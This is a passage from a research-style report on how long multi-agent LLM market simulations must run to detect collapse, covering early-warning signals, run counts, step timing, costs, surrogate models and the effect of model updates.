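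For a system with a simple pull back to equilibrium of strength κ, the lag-1 autocorrelation is e<sup>−κ</sup> and recovery takes about 1/κ steps. A value close to 1 therefore means slow recovery. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for communities in which half the agents had instructions to reject a particular value. The last column is calculated from the formula:

| Value that half the agents reject | Distance from tipping point (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
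|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

The order matches the theory, with the slowest recovery closest to the tipping point. But the two measures come from the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence.

The runs also lasted only 50 or 100 days, less than the implied recovery time of the community that rejected benevolence. Some of the autocorrelation may reflect communities that were still moving away from their starting sizes. The simple formula doesn't fit well either. When agents rejected tradition, the correlation turned negative after eight to ten days, when the formula predicts a value of about 0.7.

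Comparing four kinds of community is also easier than warning of a collapse while a market is running. The signs can be absent for several reasons:

- **The evaluator measures the wrong quantity.** *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that a system with many variables can lose stability in a direction that the measured variable barely reflects. In an AI market, prices might recover quickly from disturbances while sellers' cash recovers more and more slowly. The paper concludes that a lack of warning signs isn't evidence that a system is far from a transition.
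- **Chance causes the collapse.** A metastable market can fail without weakening first.
- **There was never much of a pull back.** Mark 0 showed no slow fluctuations near its threshold in the version where employment jumps.

False alarms are also possible. One project in *Research-Native by Construction* simulated ten linked variables and kept the system's underlying stability constant, so the system never approached a tipping point. The project gradually changed the links between the variables so that disturbances could grow for longer before fading. The standard method raised false alarms, and more data made them worse. Something similar could happen in an AI market if sellers gradually reacted more strongly to one another's prices but the market remained stable.

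The method has also performed poorly outside simulations. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that it gave beekeepers no usable warning of colony collapse. The paper also cites earlier work on false alarms about sea ice and on missed signals in the exchange rates of two major currency pairs. A warning sign in an AI market is therefore a good reason to extend a run, but seeing none doesn't justify stopping.

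### What current evaluations can rule out

The table lists the length and number of runs in several evaluations of AI agents. The last column shows the highest chance of a collapse per run that would still be compatible with every run staying healthy. (In some of these experiments, many runs did collapse.)

| Evaluation | Length of each run | Runs per condition | Collapse risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
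| *Magentic Marketplace*, shopping | One request per customer | 5 | 45% |
| Struski and colleagues, double auction | 5 rounds | 10 | 26% |
| Fu and colleagues, bank withdrawals | 12 rounds | 5 | 45% |
| Yuan and colleagues, shared resource | 12 rounds | 50 | 6% |
| Akkil and colleagues, virtual town | 15 days | 1 reported in detail | 95% |
| Saxena and colleagues, mixed share market | 50 periods | 50 | 6% |
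| Zhang and colleagues, factory community | 50 or 100 days | 3 | 63% |
| Ng and Shen, barter network | 200 rounds | 1 | 95% |
| *Agent Bazaar*, competing sellers | 365 days | 3 | 63% |
| *Vending-Bench*, single seller | Up to 2,000 messages | 5 | 45% |

None of these runs reaches the 2,048 steps at which MultiVeStA starts testing with its standard settings. The last column applies only to the length tested, so fifty healthy runs of 12 rounds are weak evidence about what happens at round 120.

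*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. The customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with it and pay. Each customer makes one request, and nobody learns from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues describe these markets as static and suggest studying how markets change over time and respond to shocks.

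In their own results, the customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. If the market continued, businesses might learn to compete on speed instead of price or quality. Five runs of a market without repeat purchases can't show such a slow decline.

A large total number of runs may also be spread across many conditions, leaving few runs of each. *CEO Arena* (2026) tests each AI agent in 24 runs of a competition between eight companies, with three runs for each of eight lineups. If all 24 runs were healthy, any particular lineup could still have a 63% chance of collapse.

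Some newer evaluations are designed to measure long-run behavior, but evaluators still have to decide when to stop a run. *EcoGym* (2026) offers business simulations with no fixed end, and *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes judging agents by outcomes such as market share after many interactions.

Telling agents the planned length of a run can change how they behave. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that had to maximise their total profit over a stated number of rounds changed their actions very slowly. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the game unstable. Hiding the length prevents agents from planning for the end of the run, but it may also create instability, so evaluators should test both with and without a stated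 length.

Running an evaluation for more rounds doesn't fix an unfair comparison. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, simulated AI agents buying and selling hotel stays. Two safety rules seemed to improve welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 for three sizes of the same model, but agents with and without the rules had also used different offer formats and ways of choosing. When these were the same for both groups, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Zhu and Chang propose a checklist that can return "Invalid" or "Inconclusive" before anyone draws a conclusion about policy. An evaluator could also use "Inconclusive" for a healthy market whose sellers were still losing cash when the run ended.

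### Rounds and clock time

The same number of steps can represent an afternoon or several centuries:

| One step | 200 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 34 hours |
| One hour | 8 days | 85 days |
| Four hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| One day | 6.6 months | 5.6 years |
| One quarter | 50 years | 512 years |

The four-hour row matches *LiveMACE* (2026), which tests AI agents that make a decision every four hours in live financial markets. An evaluator can speed up a simulation but has to wait for real prices in a live market.

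Clock time also matters because some parts of a market don't speed up when agents make decisions more often. An *Agent Bazaar* seller that does nothing goes bankrupt on day 51. If sellers changed prices every hour but still paid overheads and tax once a day, the idle seller would last more than 1,200 rounds. A test of 365 rounds would cover only 15 days, so even that seller would survive it. A test report should therefore state both the number of decisions and the time they cover.

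Changing the length of a step can also change how realistic a simulation is. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) compares simulated economies of 100 agents with daily, monthly and yearly steps. One version, with fairly complex written rules, scored 29.5% on reproducing turning points when steps were daily, 44.2% when they were monthly and 49.3% when they were yearly.

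### The cost of longer runs

Long runs are expensive when a language model makes every decision. Zhang and colleagues' 312 runs used 1.3 billion tokens, which cost about $3,700 at standard prices, or about $12 per run. The average run lasted 46 days and had 16 residents alive at a time.

At the same rate, one run of 2,048 days would cost about $530, and 20 runs of twice that length would cost about $21,000. A transient of 4 million days, like the one in the betting market, would cost about a million dollars to simulate once. These agents remember only the last three days, which limits the cost of each decision. If agents reread a growing history, each decision would cost more as the run went on.

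Time is another constraint. Vandin and colleagues cut the analysis of their large simulated economy from 15 days to 16 hours by spreading separate runs across the cores of one computer. The same method can't shorten a single long run, because each round depends on the result of the one before.

One way to save money is to replace the language model with a simple rule. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fits such a rule to a small number of a model's answers, then runs any number of agents that follow it on a laptop. The paper reproduces eight published simulations, including De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiment. Whether the method works depends mainly on what each agent can see. According to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), such shortcuts are appealing because most simulations with language models have at most about a thousand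 agents, and making them more faithful usually takes more model calls and more time.

Stand-ins are weakest at reproducing rare behaviour, which may be what causes a collapse. If a model makes a disastrous choice once in 1,000 decisions, 100 sample answers have a 90% chance of missing it. A stand-in based on those answers would then never make that choice, however long the simulation ran. A stand-in may also draw each agent's mistakes independently, whereas copies of one language model can all make the same mistake in the same round, as they seem to have done in GovSim. Answers collected in a healthy market may not show how the model behaves when it is nearly bankrupt.

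An evaluator could therefore use stand-ins to decide where to spend the budget. The evaluator could run them for 100,000 rounds under many conditions to find likely thresholds and estimate how long the market takes to settle, then run the market at full length with the language model under the few conditions that look most dangerous. If the language model's early results differ from the stand-in's, the evaluator should collect more answers from the model before relying on the stand-in's long simulation.

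### When a model update restarts the transient

Each update to the agents may force the market to settle again, so if sellers change prices only once a day, the market may never finish settling. With a new version every 90 days, it would have only 90 rounds between updates, and a 2,048-round test would describe a state it never reaches.

Model updates are more frequent across the market than for any one seller. If five sellers use models from different developers and each developer updates its model every 90 days, one of the five models changes every 18 days on average.

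After an update, the new version inherits the seller's cash, stock and debts, and sometimes its notes. A test that starts the new version with fresh accounts could miss a failure that began under the old one. The evaluator could run the old version for 300 rounds, replace it without changing the accounts, and continue for another 1,000. A second set of runs should keep the old version throughout. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether the update caused a later collapse.

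The count of rounds without a collapse also starts again with each new version. If one version runs 10,000 rounds without a collapse, and the risk is the same in every round, its average wait for a collapse is probably at least 3,300 rounds. That figure doesn't apply to the next version, which may price its goods differently from the start.
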